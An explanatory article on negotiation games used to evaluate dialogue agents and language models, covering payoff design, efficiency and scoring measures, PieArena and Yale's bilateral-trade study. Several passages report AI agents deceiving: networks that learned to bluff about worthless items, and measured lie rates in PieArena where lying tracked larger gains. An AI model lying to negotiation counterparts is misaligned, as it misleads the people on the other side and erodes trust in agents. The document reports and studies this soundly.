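# Negotiation dialogue as a test of AI agents: hidden priorities, human data and task design

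## What negotiation games are and why they are used to test dialogue agents

A negotiation game is an exercise in which two or more parties try to reach an agreement by talking, and each scores the result by different values. Business schools use such games to teach bargaining, and psychologists use them to study it. Computer scientists use them to build and test dialogue agents, which are programs that hold a conversation to get something done. In a typical game, two players divide a small stock of goods. Each has a sheet showing how many points every item is worth to them. Neither sees the other's sheet, so they can learn what the other side wants only by asking, making offers and watching the response.

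Gratch, DeVault and colleagues (2015), in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, define negotiation broadly as dialogue aimed at agreement between parties who see their interests, beliefs or ways of reaching shared goals as diverging. For research, they narrow this to the multi-issue bargaining task, a game with only a few numbers in it, which they say had become the de facto standard in both the social and computer sciences.

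### The parts of the game

An issue is one matter that the parties have to settle. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Integrative negotiation* gives the example of a job offer, where the issues might be salary, benefits and start date. Each issue has several possible levels, such as different salary figures, and a deal fixes one level for every issue. Each party gets some payoff from each level and, in the usual version, adds up the payoffs to score the deal. Gratch and colleagues use an antique shop game in which two people divide three crates of records, two lamps and a painting. The levels are how many of each item one person takes: zero to three crates, zero to two lamps, and zero or one painting, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible deals.

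A party's priority order is its ranking of the issues by how much each is worth to it. In most experiments, the researcher gives participants these values on the private sheet. Using these assigned preferences instead of what participants actually want accounts for much of the method's convenience.

Dialogue researchers usually cite *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (Fershtman, 1990) for the task, although that paper has a narrower subject. Fershtman's players disagree about which issues matter most and settle them one at a time, in an order that they can also bargain over. The order can change the outcome and can leave the players with a deal that wastes value. Dialogue games keep the differing priorities but usually drop the agenda, so that players can discuss everything at once and trade one issue against another. They also hide the players' values from each other, which Fershtman's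 game does not.

A game's private information is what one party knows and the other does not. It usually includes the priority order and the point values, and often the walk-away value, which is what a party gets if there is no deal. In the negotiation literature, the option that provides this value is called the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. A player in the antique shop who already has a tentative offer worth $150 from someone else has no reason to accept less than $150. A good alternative gives a player power, but Gratch and colleagues add that whether this power leads to better terms depends on how each side shapes the other's perceptions.

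### One deal, worked through

*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) is a human-human corpus, a collection of recorded dialogues in which both parties are people. Its camping game is small enough to work through by hand. Two campsite neighbours who already have basic supplies divide nine extra packages, three each of food, water and firewood. Each player receives a random priority order for the three items. A package of the top item is worth 5 points, the middle item 4 and the lowest 3, so a player who got all nine packages would score 36. If either player walks away, both get the equivalent of 5 points.

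In a sample dialogue from the corpus, the first player (P1) ranks water first, then food, then firewood. The second (P2) ranks food first, then firewood, then water. They settle as follows.

| Item | Worth to P1 | Worth to P2 | P1 takes | P2 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 5 | 3 | 3 (15 points) | 0 |
| Food | 4 | 5 | 1 (4 points) | 2 (10 points) |
| Firewood | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 (12 points) |
| Total | | | 19 points | 22 points |

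P1 opens by asking what P2 would like. P2 mentions firewood, which is only P2's second priority. P1 replies, truthfully, that big fires don't matter much to P1's group and that extra water would be better. P2 then says water is "a little important to us too", although it is P2's lowest priority, and offers all the water in exchange for all the food. P1 refuses, citing the group's morale, and asks for one package of food. P2 points out that P1 has already admitted not caring about fires, and proposes the division in the table. P1 accepts without enthusiasm.

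The joint points of a deal are the sum of both scores, here 19 + 22 = 41. The sum is highest when each package goes to whoever values it more. P1 would then get all the water for 15 points, and P2 would get all the food and firewood for 15 and 12, for a total of 42. The actual deal falls one point short because P1 has a package of food that is worth 4 points to P1 but would be worth 5 to P2.

The deal is still Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other deal would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Because all the scores are whole numbers, any such improvement would have to raise the joint total from 41 to at least 42, which is the maximum. Only one division reaches 42, because no package is worth the same to both players, and that division would reduce P1's score from 19 to 15. P1 would have to give up its package of food to add that one joint point, and it has no reason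 to do so without getting something in return.

Suppose instead that P1 had received two water, one food and two firewood, for 20 points, leaving P2 with one water, two food and one firewood, for 17. This deal is inefficient because both players could still do better. If P1 swapped a package of firewood for P2's package of water, P1 would gain 2 points and P2 would gain 1.

A game normally has many efficient deals, and most fall below the joint maximum. Gratch and colleagues at one point use "the Pareto efficient solution" for the deal with the most joint points, although their own graph shows a whole frontier of efficient deals. An efficient deal can also be unfair. If P1 took all nine packages, the score would be 36 to 0, and the deal would be efficient because any change would lower P1's score. P2 would do better to reject that deal, because the walk-away value is 5 points.

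The camping deal works well because the two players have different priority orders. Negotiation researchers call this situation integrative because both sides can gain by trading an issue they care less about for one they care more about. If both had drawn the same order, each package would have been worth the same to both players. Their joint total would then have been 36 however they split the goods, and every point one player gained would have been a point less for the other. Researchers call that situation distributive. An everyday example is haggling over a single price, though the Harvard Program on Negotiation observes that many apparently distributive negotiations turn out to be integrative once the parties bring in other issues.

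A player can't tell from one sheet alone which of the two situations this is. Inexperienced negotiators tend to assume the distributive one, an error psychologists call the fixed-pie bias, so they never ask the questions that would reveal a useful trade. Gratch and colleagues note that people often miss efficient deals even when all the information is public.

### Why researchers test agents this way

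A program that books restaurant tables has to find out the date, the time and the number of guests, and it may have to cope with a user who changes plans halfway through. But it has no interests separate from the user's, so a direct question will normally get a straight answer. A negotiating agent can't safely assume this. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that cooperative conversation follows certain maxims, such as being truthful and giving as much information as the other person needs. Gratch and colleagues point out that negotiators routinely break these maxims. They hedge, obscure or lie about their preferences, or they reveal a little in the hope of getting a little back. An agent that took P2's remark about water at face value would have been misled, though the remark was not strictly false, since water was still worth 3 points a package to P2.

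Pure competition would also be a poor test of dialogue, because the players would have little reason to tell each other anything. In bargaining, players compete but need each other's agreement. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, used a game about dividing books, hats and balls. The items are worth a total of 10 points to each player, but the values are set so that the players cannot both score 10, and both score zero if they fail to agree. Each player therefore has to press for the items they want while keeping the other willing to make a deal.

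Open-ended chat allows the same freedom of language, but it has no score. Researchers have to ask people whether a chat went well, and people differ about what makes a good conversation. In a bargaining game, researchers can use the final division and both players' private point values to compute each side's points, the joint points and whether the deal was efficient, and they can score human players the same way. In the human dialogues that Lewis and colleagues collected, 80.1% of pairs reached agreement and 76.9% of the agreed deals were Pareto-efficient. Nearly a quarter of the successful pairs therefore missed a deal that would have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the other.

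Perhaps the best reason for using these games is that they can show when an agent talks well but bargains badly. Lewis and colleagues first trained a small recurrent neural network to imitate the human dialogues. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Against human partners it averaged 4.7 points to their 5.8, counting failed negotiations as zero. That score doesn't show how well current systems bargain, but large language models have shown a similar weakness. In *PrefBench* (May 2026), language models sold customised vehicles to simulated buyers whose willingness to pay was hidden. Over 7,500 episodes, which also included simple rule-based sellers for comparison, the language models could make valid moves and seek agreement while still bargaining weakly for profit. A test that counted only completed deals would have missed this. The buyers were synthetic partners, programs that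 stand in for people, so the result doesn't show how the same sellers would do against humans.

Points seem to leave out some of what people want from a negotiation, such as fairness and staying on good terms. Chawla and colleagues also asked players how satisfied they were and how much they liked their opponent. Some players who had scored badly were satisfied because the other side's reasons had seemed justified to them. Judged by points alone, these negotiations failed, but the researchers think they could reasonably be called successes and recommend looking at all of these measures together. Points are still useful because they measure how well a player served the interests on the sheet, which is a large part of the job for an agent acting on somebody's behalf.

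### From menus to language models

Early games between people and agents mostly excluded free language because programs could not reliably understand it. A late and elaborate example is IAGO, the web platform that Mell and Gratch (2017) present in *Grumpy & Pinocchio*. A person divides gold, iron, bananas and spices with an agent by building offers on screen, choosing emoticons and picking preset messages, such as one saying that they like one item more than another. Around the same time, researchers were using hidden human operators to try to move beyond preset messages. In *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent*, DeVault, Mell and Gratch (2015) recorded people negotiating with each other and then, in the same scenario, with an on-screen character controlled by an operator. Lewis and colleagues adapted that task to typed chat and gathered 5,808 dialogues, enough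 to train a network directly on the text. They then improved it through self-play, in which an agent practises against a copy of itself or a closely related model. More corpora followed, and *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists fifteen datasets, nine integrative and six distributive. From 2023, researchers were also having general-purpose language models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 bargain from written instructions, without training them on a negotiation corpus. *PieArena* (2026) used such models in human-AI dialogues, in which students on a negotiation course bargained with agents by text. They began with a sale exercise, where 92.1% of the 89 completed sessions ended in a deal, and later negotiated a multi-issue hiring case.

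For most of this history, the agents had nothing at stake outside the laboratory, but they now negotiate real deals. By July 2026, companies' agents were already negotiating supplier contracts while the companies worked out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models struck 186 deals over the real belongings of 69 employees, in ordinary language and without a fixed protocol. In parallel runs of the same market, people represented by the weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, got worse prices than those represented by Claude Opus 4.5, and mostly didn't notice. If that holds more widely (the participants were volunteers from a single company), user satisfaction will not show whether an agent bargains well, and testing it will require measuring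 the deals themselves.

Some open questions about negotiating agents go beyond how many points they score. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an October article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times story that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers serve a client's interests while still considering whether the outcome is fair. The company is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent.

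## Setting the priorities, payoffs and scores

The payoff sheets largely determine which skills a negotiation game can measure. A designer has to choose how many issues there are, what each is worth, how similar the two sides' priorities are, and what each side gets without a deal. The designer also has to choose a scoring formula, which can change whether the same deal rates as excellent or mediocre.

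### The number of issues

If price is the only issue, the parties can't trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. A one-issue game can still test whether an agent gets a good price and walks away when it should, but not whether it finds out what the other side cares about most. Two issues allow only two possible priority orders, so a single truthful answer reveals the order. Three issues allow six orders, four allow 24 and five allow 120.

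More issues also mean more possible deals. The camping game that Chawla and colleagues designed has 64 (4 × 4 × 4). A researcher can find the best deal by scoring all 64 with a computer, but the players have to find it by talking.

The hiring cases in *PieArena* are larger. The players negotiate a salary and bonus, which can take any value, and choose the start date, location, job assignment and benefits from lists of options. The recruiter and the candidate have opposed interests on some issues and shared interests on others, so a player who assumes they disagree on everything may fight over a term that both sides want.

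Gains from trade can come from differing beliefs as well as differing priorities. In another *PieArena* case, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus due only if regulators approve the invention. The firm thinks approval is unlikely, while the inventor is more hopeful. Suppose the firm puts the chance at 10% and the inventor at 60%. A bonus of $1 million then has an expected cost of $100,000 to the firm and an expected value of $600,000 to the inventor, so both expect to gain by moving money from the upfront payment into the bonus. The joint gain is large by their own estimates, although at least one of those estimates must be wrong.

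### What each item is worth

Lewis and colleagues generated new values for each player in their game of books, hats and balls, subject to three rules. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both. The last rule prevents the players from both scoring 10.

These rules still allow very different games. For example, the pool might contain one book, two hats and two balls. If a hat is worth 4 points to the first player and nothing to the second, a ball is worth nothing to the first and 4 to the second, and the book is worth 2 to both, the players can score 10 and 8, for a total of 18. If the first player instead values every item at 2, while the second values the book at 4, each hat at 1 and each ball at 2, their highest possible total is 12. An average of 6 points per player is therefore the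 maximum in the second game but well below the maximum of 9 in the first, so raw averages mean little unless the agents play the same scenarios.

Zero values also let a player bluff by pretending to want an item that is worth nothing to them, then giving it up as if it were a concession. Lewis and colleagues found their networks doing this, though nobody had programmed them to. A bluffer has more to lose in the camping game, where giving up even a lowest-priority package forfeits 3 points and a partner who calls the bluff may hand over the wrong goods.

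The camping game gives every player the same three values, 5, 4 and 3, and changes only their order, so neither player starts with a better set of values and researchers can compare raw scores directly. Chawla and colleagues paid each participant $2 plus 8.33 cents for every point, so the 19 and 22 points in the sample dialogue earned bonuses of about $1.58 and $1.83. Lewis and colleagues instead paid 15 cents a dialogue plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score, so a player who could not reach the maximum had little financial reason to prefer seven points to six.

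### How far the two priority orders agree

Once the values are fixed, how much the players can gain by trading depends on how their priority orders differ. In the camping game, the maximum joint score is the sum of the higher of the two players' values for each item, multiplied by three because there are three packages of each. The table shows this maximum for a first player who ranks water first, then food, then firewood, using both the game's values and hypothetical values of 5, 3 and 1.

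| Second player's order | Maximum joint points with 5/4/3 | Maximum joint points with 5/3/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Water, food, firewood | 36 | 27 |
| Food, water, firewood | 39 | 33 |
| Water, firewood, food | 39 | 33 |
| Food, firewood, water | 42 | 39 |
| Firewood, water, food | 42 | 39 |
| Firewood, food, water | 42 | 39 |

Random draws make all six pairings equally likely. On average, one pairing in six has nothing to gain from trading, two in six can gain 3 joint points over an even split, and three in six can gain 6. In a small test, one agent could beat another simply by drawing better pairings. A researcher can avoid this by giving both agents the same set of draws. Leaving out the pairings with identical orders would be a mistake, because an agent could then learn to propose a trade every time without finding out whether there is anything to gain from one.

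The three pairings that reach 42 also differ in how evenly the players can split the points. When the orders are exact opposites, each player takes all of their favourite item for 15 points, which leaves three packages of food worth 4 points each to both. They can divide the food 2 to 1 and finish with 23 and 19. In the other two pairings, including the one in the sample dialogue, they can reach 42 only if one player takes all of two items and the other takes all of the third, for scores of 27 and 15.

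### How the spread of points affects the test

If a pair that could reach 42 joint points split every item evenly instead, each player would get 18 points, for a joint total of 36. (This split is hypothetical, since three packages don't divide evenly.) Perfect trading would add 6 points, or 17%. With values of 5, 3 and 1, the same split would give 27 joint points and perfect trading would give 39, which is 44% more.

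The wider spread of values does not make trading more visible in the joint points on completed deals. Each of the wider values is twice the original value minus 5, so for any given division of the nine packages, the joint total under 5/3/1 is twice the total under 5/4/3, minus 45. If a researcher scored the same completed deals both ways, both the differences between agents and the noise would double.

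The spread does matter for a player's own score. In the sample dialogue, the first player took three packages of water and one of food for 19 points. One water, two food and two firewood would also have been worth 19. So under 5/4/3, an agent that gets an extra package can score as well as one that gets the packages it values most. Under 5/3/1, the first set would be worth 18 points and the second only 13.

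The choice of point values matters again once the average includes failed negotiations. With 5/4/3 and a walk-away value of 5 points each, a pair that fails to agree scores 26 points less in total than it would with an even split, while perfect trading adds at most 6. One failure therefore cancels the benefit of perfect trading in four other negotiations. Under 5/3/1, with the same walk-away value, a failed pair scores 17 points less than with an even split, and perfect trading adds up to 12. An average over all negotiations in the original game will mostly reflect how often an agent closes a deal, so a researcher who wants to know whether it finds trades will have to look at the completed deals separately.

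The spread of values may also affect how participants behave. Under the original values, perfect trading gains the two players a combined 50 cents, and a player who has already secured an even split may not think that is worth asking several more questions. A much wider spread would strengthen the incentive, but it could also make the game too easy, since players will readily give up something that is worth almost nothing to them.

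### Walk-away values and games where no deal is right

A player who walks away scores zero in the book, hat and ball game and 5 in the camping game, where an even split is worth 18. Both games therefore reward agreement in almost every case, so an agent that can't refuse a deal will rarely score lower because of it.

Higher walk-away values would change this. Suppose each player could get 18 points elsewhere. Two players with identical priorities would then have no deal that both preferred to walking away, since they have only 36 points to divide. The pair in the sample dialogue could still agree on their deal, which gave them 19 and 22 points. Players would know their own alternatives from the start, but they would have to learn about each other's priorities to find out whether a worthwhile deal existed.

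The zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA, is the set of deals that both sides prefer to walking away. A sale is the simplest setting for creating an empty ZOPA. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives the buyer a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. If the buyer's maximum is $80 and the seller's minimum is $100, any price leaves at least one of them worse off than no sale. The paper reports that frontier models accept losing deals and fail to walk away when no profitable trade exists, and suggests that pre-training rewards fluency and agreeableness more than hard bargaining.

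The payoff formula gives an agent minus infinity for breaking its own price limit. This expresses the rule that an agent must never do so, but it makes average payoffs useless, because a single violation brings the average to minus infinity however many good deals the agent makes. Violations should therefore be counted separately.

*PieArena* uses a case with no ZOPA to screen models. It started with 326 chat models and required each to walk away reliably from a site purchase in which no deal could benefit both sides. Models also had to complete a multi-issue negotiation without accepting less than their walk-away value. After these tests, some practical filters and the addition of newer models, the final pool had 13 models. Even in this pool, ERNIE 4.5 respected its walk-away value in only 95.0% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.5%, while most of the others were at or near 100%. The screening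 makes comparisons within the pool cleaner, but the published scores come from models that had already shown some ability to refuse a deal.

### Scoring a single deal

Own points are the obvious score for an agent that represents one person, because they measure what the agent won for its side. But a high score could come from a clever trade or from an opponent who conceded everything. Joint points show whether the players found the trades, but not who benefited.

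Both totals include points that the players could have had without a deal. *PieArena* removes these by subtracting each side's walk-away value from its score. If u₁ and u₂ are the two scores and b₁ and b₂ the walk-away values, the gains are s₁ = u₁ − b₁ and s₂ = u₂ − b₂. Their sum is the "total pie". Dividing the total pie by the largest one available measures efficiency. The first player's share of the gains is s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).

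Another score multiplies the two sides' gains instead of adding them. This follows the mathematician John Nash, whose 1950 theory of bargaining selects the deal with the highest product. The normalised Nash product is a deal's product, s₁ × s₂, divided by the highest product available. It is 1 for the deal Nash's theory selects and 0 if either side gains nothing.

The next table applies these measures to the players in the sample dialogue, who each have a walk-away value of 5 points. The largest available joint gain is 42 − 10 = 32, and the largest product is 14 × 17 = 238.

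| Deal | Scores | Joint points | Share of maximum joint gain | First player's share of gains | Normalised Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deal they made | 19 and 22 | 41 | 97% | 45% | 1.00 |
| Every package to whoever values it more | 15 and 27 | 42 | 100% | 31% | 0.92 |
| An inefficient deal | 20 and 17 | 37 | 84% | 56% | 0.76 |
| First player takes all the water and food | 27 and 12 | 39 | 91% | 76% | 0.65 |
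| No deal | 5 and 5 | 10 | 0% | Undefined | 0 |

The measures rank different deals highest. The first player scores the most points by taking all the water and food. Joint points are highest for the division that leaves the first player with 15, and the Nash product is highest for the deal that the two people made. The share of the maximum joint gain is higher for the lopsided 27–12 deal than for the inefficient 20–17 one, because it does not depend on who gets the gain.

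The score also depends on where zero is set. An even split with no trading scores 36 out of 42, or 86%, as a share of joint points. As a share of the joint gain above the walk-away values, it scores 26 out of 32, or 81%. If the researcher counts only what trading adds to an even split, the even split scores zero and the actual deal scores 5 out of 6, or 83%. This last measure seems the most informative for testing whether agents discover hidden priorities, because the other two give high scores to an agent that has found no useful trades. However, it is undefined for pairs with identical priority orders.

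Adding the two players' points also assumes that a point is worth the same to both. This is reasonable in the camping game, where each point earns either player 8.33 cents, but would be harder to defend if the players had invented their own scales. The normalised Nash product avoids the assumption, since doubling all of one player's values, including the walk-away value, doubles both the product and its maximum. But it depends heavily on accurate walk-away values, and a score of 0.65 doesn't show which player did badly. The first player's share of the gains is just as sensitive to the walk-away values. If that player's walk-away value had been 15 instead of 5, the same 19 points would have represented 19% of the gains rather than 45%.

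### Scoring many negotiations

A researcher who averages an agent's own points has to decide whether to include failed negotiations. Lewis and colleagues reported the average with and without them for four versions of their 2017 network, each playing against people. The first version only imitated human dialogues, and the second added self-play. The third used planning: it simulated possible continuations of the conversation and chose the message with the best expected score. The fourth combined self-play with planning. The human partners' averages are in brackets.

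| Agent | Points, with failures as zero | Points, completed deals only | Agreement rate | Completed deals that were Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 (5.8) | 6.2 (7.6) | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Self-play | 4.3 (5.0) | 6.4 (7.5) | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Planning | 5.2 (5.4) | 7.1 (7.4) | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Self-play and planning | 4.6 (4.2) | 8.0 (7.1) | 57.2% | 82.4% |

On completed deals, the combined agent scored clearly higher than the other three. But it failed to reach agreement 43% of the time, and with those failures included it scored slightly less than the simple imitator. A customer who wanted to beat the other side might still choose it, since it was the only version to outscore its human partners, but planning alone earned the most points overall.

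Agreement rate is a flawed measure because an agent can reach 100% by accepting every offer. In games with an empty ZOPA, a high rate is a fault. The rate of efficient deals can also mislead, because researchers calculate it only for negotiations that succeeded. An agent that drives difficult partners away may appear more efficient because its remaining deals were the easy ones.

Chawla and colleagues used five-point ratings of satisfaction and liking to measure how people felt, which none of these figures shows. Liking is especially relevant when the parties will meet again, since a bad relationship in an early round can hurt later ones. Satisfaction is harder to interpret, since someone who happily settles for an even split may never learn that a trade would have given both sides more. Both ratings require human participants, because it isn't clear what the answers would measure if two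 copies of a language model filled in the questionnaire.

MERIT scores agents by human bargaining preferences. Such a score could reflect things that a payoff sheet omits, but it would also reflect human mistakes. People who assume that one side can gain only what the other loses may prefer an agent that wins concessions to one that asks useful questions. I would be wary of using this kind of score without also reporting the points from the payoff sheet.

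### PieArena's ranking and behaviour measures

*PieArena* has the fullest scoring scheme so far for negotiations between AI agents. It tests the ability to create joint gains separately from the ability to claim a share of them. In the test of joint gains, two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer 20 times. Their joint gain measures how well the model cooperates with a partner like itself, but not how it would do against a rival. In the test of claiming, different models face each other in a hiring case, the licensing case and a negotiation over a contractor's price. Each pair plays six times in each arrangement of roles, with each side speaking first equally often.

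These results describe models from 2025. In games between two copies of the same model, GPT-5 reached 96.0% of the maximum joint gain, Claude Opus 4.5 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%, compared with 87.4% for 23 pairs of business students. When the researchers prompted the agents to track the other side's preferences and plan each round, Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86.0%, while GPT-5 gained only one percentage point. Some of the weaker scores were therefore partly due to how the researchers had set up the agents.

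For the cross-model games, the researchers needed a ranking method that could use the size of each win. The standard Bradley–Terry–Luce model estimates each competitor's skill from wins and losses, so it treats a 51–49 split of the gains like a 95–5 split. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, also depend on the order in which the games are processed. *PieArena* instead predicts the share of the gains that the first side will receive:

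η = (θ₁ − θ₂) + γx + φ

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' skills, and x is +1 if the first side speaks first and −1 if it speaks second. The researchers estimate γ (the effect of speaking first) and φ (the advantage of having the first role in that scenario). The second line converts the total into an expected share, μ, between 0 and 1. All else equal, a skill advantage of 0.5 changes an even split to about 62–38.

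The corrections for role and speaking order can matter as much as skill. In the contractor case, without the extra prompts, the role correction φ was 0.470 and the speaking-order correction γ was −0.109. If two models were equally skilled, the one in the first role would be expected to get about 59% of the gains if it spoke first and 64% if it spoke second. A leaderboard that ignored roles could make this advantage look like a difference in ability.

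The researchers use a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how actual shares vary around the expected share μ. Its variance is μ(1 − μ) / (1 + κ), where κ is a precision that they estimate for each scenario. κ was 11.91 in the contractor case and 2.30 in the hiring case. For evenly matched models, these values imply standard deviations of about 14 and 28 percentage points. A researcher would therefore need roughly four times as many hiring negotiations as contractor negotiations to measure an average share equally well.

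On negotiations held out from the fitting, the researchers' model had a mean squared error of 0.0332, compared with 0.0446 for Elo and 0.0384 for the best version of Bradley–Terry–Luce. Its predictions were still off by an average of about 14 percentage points, so it is better suited to ranking models over many games than to predicting a particular deal. A single skill number also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which could happen if certain bargaining styles work especially well against others. The ranking should be reported with the agreement rates, which ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE 4.5 to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, because a negotiation that ends without a deal produces no gains to share.

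*PieArena* also measures how the agents behaved. Computation accuracy ranged from 100% for GPT-5.2 to 5.4% for GPT-4.1. The Claude 4.5 models often failed to give the final deal in the required format. Only 68.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's outputs were valid, and the invalid ones frequently added explanatory text to an otherwise correct answer. This fault matters in an agent that has to work with other software, but it isn't a failure to bargain.

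Language models judged lying and reputation with the negotiators' identities hidden, and the researchers checked these judgments against human annotations. Lie rates in the cross-model games were 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% for Grok 4. Rates were often higher when price was the only issue. The rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6.4% in the multi-issue games to 46.8% in the price game. The researchers think this is because a seller's stories about costs or rival quotes are hard to check. If they are right, the number of issues affects how much deception appears in a test.

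Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the gains. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the two sides' lying was associated with a share about 1.9 percentage points larger, while the same increase in relative reputation was associated with a share 1.8 points smaller. These correlations are modest and don't establish that lying caused the better results, and Grok 4 did well while lying comparatively little. But a leaderboard needs to report the lie rate next to the score, because a score based only on outcomes gives full credit for any advantage gained by lying, and a developer who trained agents to raise that score could end up training them to deceive.

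### Yale's 15,000 simulated negotiations

In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading AI models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relays the announcement, which doesn't name the models or the paper. The analysis is almost certainly the study by Bergemann and colleagues that Yale's Cowles Foundation issued as a discussion paper in April, because the figures match. *PieArena* is a separate project, although both come largely from Yale and the *PieArena* team thanks Bergemann and Ghili in its acknowledgments.

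The two projects also test different things. Bergemann and colleagues study the sale of a single item, in which the buyer and seller each have a secret price limit and negotiate only over price. Every model plays both buyer and seller against every model. The agents can chat freely, but they make and accept offers through separate software commands. Only these formal offers count, so scoring doesn't depend on deciding whether "I've seen these go for $200" is an offer, a bluff or a remark about the market.

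Bergemann and colleagues score each agent on whether it respects its price limit, how much of the available gain it captures and how often it reaches a deal. The last two measures conflicted for Lewis and colleagues' combined agent, but here the most successful model had both the largest share of the gains and the highest deal rate. As a seller, it opened far above its cost and then lowered its price gradually. A buyer with a high limit might accept an early, expensive offer, while a buyer with a low limit could wait for a cheaper one, so the seller earned more from those willing to pay more without losing the others. Models that conceded quickly as buyers gave up this advantage and had both the lowest share of the gains and the fewest deals.

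The Yale study's findings are probably compatible with those from an MIT competition, though they may seem to conflict. According to MIT Sloan, many entrants in the competition, which ran more than 180,000 negotiations, wrongly assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. The winning seller in the Yale study made aggressive opening offers, but it also made the concessions needed to close the deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the paper on the MIT competition, treats warmth and dominance as separate qualities, so an agent can be friendly and still press hard for its terms. A single label such as "aggressive" covers too many different ways of bargaining.

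Bergemann and colleagues also broke down their results by item value. Strong models captured a similar share of the gains on cheap and expensive goods, while weaker ones did well only on expensive goods, where a wide gap between the two price limits left more room for mistakes. A test made up mostly of items with wide gaps could therefore make weak agents look competent.

In the same study, the researchers also used a score as a training target. They first trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, to imitate successful negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but reduced the number of deals they made. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for their negotiation outcomes, then brought the deal rate back up but reversed some of the earlier improvement. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting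 a losing one. They propose adding an explicit penalty for breaking the price limit, and training agents to respect the limit before rewarding them for larger gains.

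## Deciding what each side knows

Negotiation games usually hide each player's sheet from the other, but a designer can make both sheets public, show both to only one player, or give each player a hint, such as the partner's ranking without the points. Players who know more at the start have less to find out by talking.

### What hidden priorities test

If both sheets were public, players in the camping game could calculate the best division and would only have to negotiate how to split the points. When the sheets are hidden, players also have to ask useful questions, work out their partner's priorities from answers and offers, choose what to reveal in return, and judge whether their partner is telling the truth. Judging truthfulness matters a good deal when agents lie as often as some did in *PieArena*, where the highest rate was 39.9%.

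Choosing what to reveal is hard because the same fact can help both players or be used against the one who shares it. In the sample dialogue, P1 truthfully said that big fires didn't matter, which suggested a trade, but P2 later cited the remark when pressing for all the firewood. Naming a top priority is riskier, because a partner who knows that P1 wants water most can offer all the water and keep everything else, scoring 27 points to P1's 15. But if neither player reveals anything, they can find a good trade only by luck.

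The harm from revealing a secret also depends on the kind of secret. A player's priority order shows the partner which trades might be possible, while its walk-away value shows the least it would accept. An agent that handles its priorities sensibly may still reveal its client's price limit, and a test that hides only priorities won't detect this.

### The fixed-pie belief

Bergemann and colleagues cite two psychology sources on the fixed-pie belief, the assumption that the other side wants the same things. Bazerman and Neale (1992) list it among negotiators' common biases, and Thompson and Hrebec (1996) found that people routinely miss chances to trade, even in cooperative settings.

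In the camping game, the belief is wrong for five out of six random pairings. In those five, perfect trading would add an average of 4.8 joint points to an even split. Two players who both hold the belief will tend to divide each item as evenly as they can and finish with about 18 points each, and they can't tell from the result that they missed a better deal.

The agent in *ASTRA* (2025) asks about the partner's preferences early on, checks the answers against the partner's offers, and keeps revising its estimate. If the answer is unclear, it assumes that the partner's preferences are the reverse of its own. With random priority orders, an exact reversal is no more likely than an exact match, but wrongly assuming a reversal usually does less harm. The agent still proposes a trade and learns something from the refusal, whereas it would never propose the trade if it wrongly assumed a match.

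### Why private information can prevent a trade

Two sides can miss a worthwhile trade without either making a mistake. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers one seller, one buyer and a single object. Each side knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the odds for the other side's value. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. Lecture notes from Ohio State University also specify that every value within a range has some chance of occurring.

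Under these conditions, no procedure can do all of the following:

- make honesty the best policy for both sides;
- leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part;
- run without money from outside;
- complete every sale in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The result covers ordinary haggling as well as formal auctions. This is because, for any bargaining game that both sides play as well as they can, there is a procedure with the same outcome in which they report their values honestly.

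Each side gains by exaggerating. A seller who would accept $40 may hold out for $60, hoping the buyer can afford it, and a buyer who would pay $55 may offer $35, hoping the seller will take it. Sometimes they walk away from a sale that would have suited both. A procedure that rewarded honesty could remove the temptation to exaggerate, but the rewards would cost more than the sales bring in.

Suppose that both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. The procedure with the highest expected gains completes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. It completes 56% of the worthwhile sales but achieves 84% of the possible gains, because the sales it misses are the least valuable.

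Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the theorem depends on assuming that a party's satisfaction rises in step with money. If the parties dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough, they can trade efficiently despite their secrets. The theorem also concerns only one object. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, need a separate model even for two assets, and each side's private information in that model has three dimensions instead of one.

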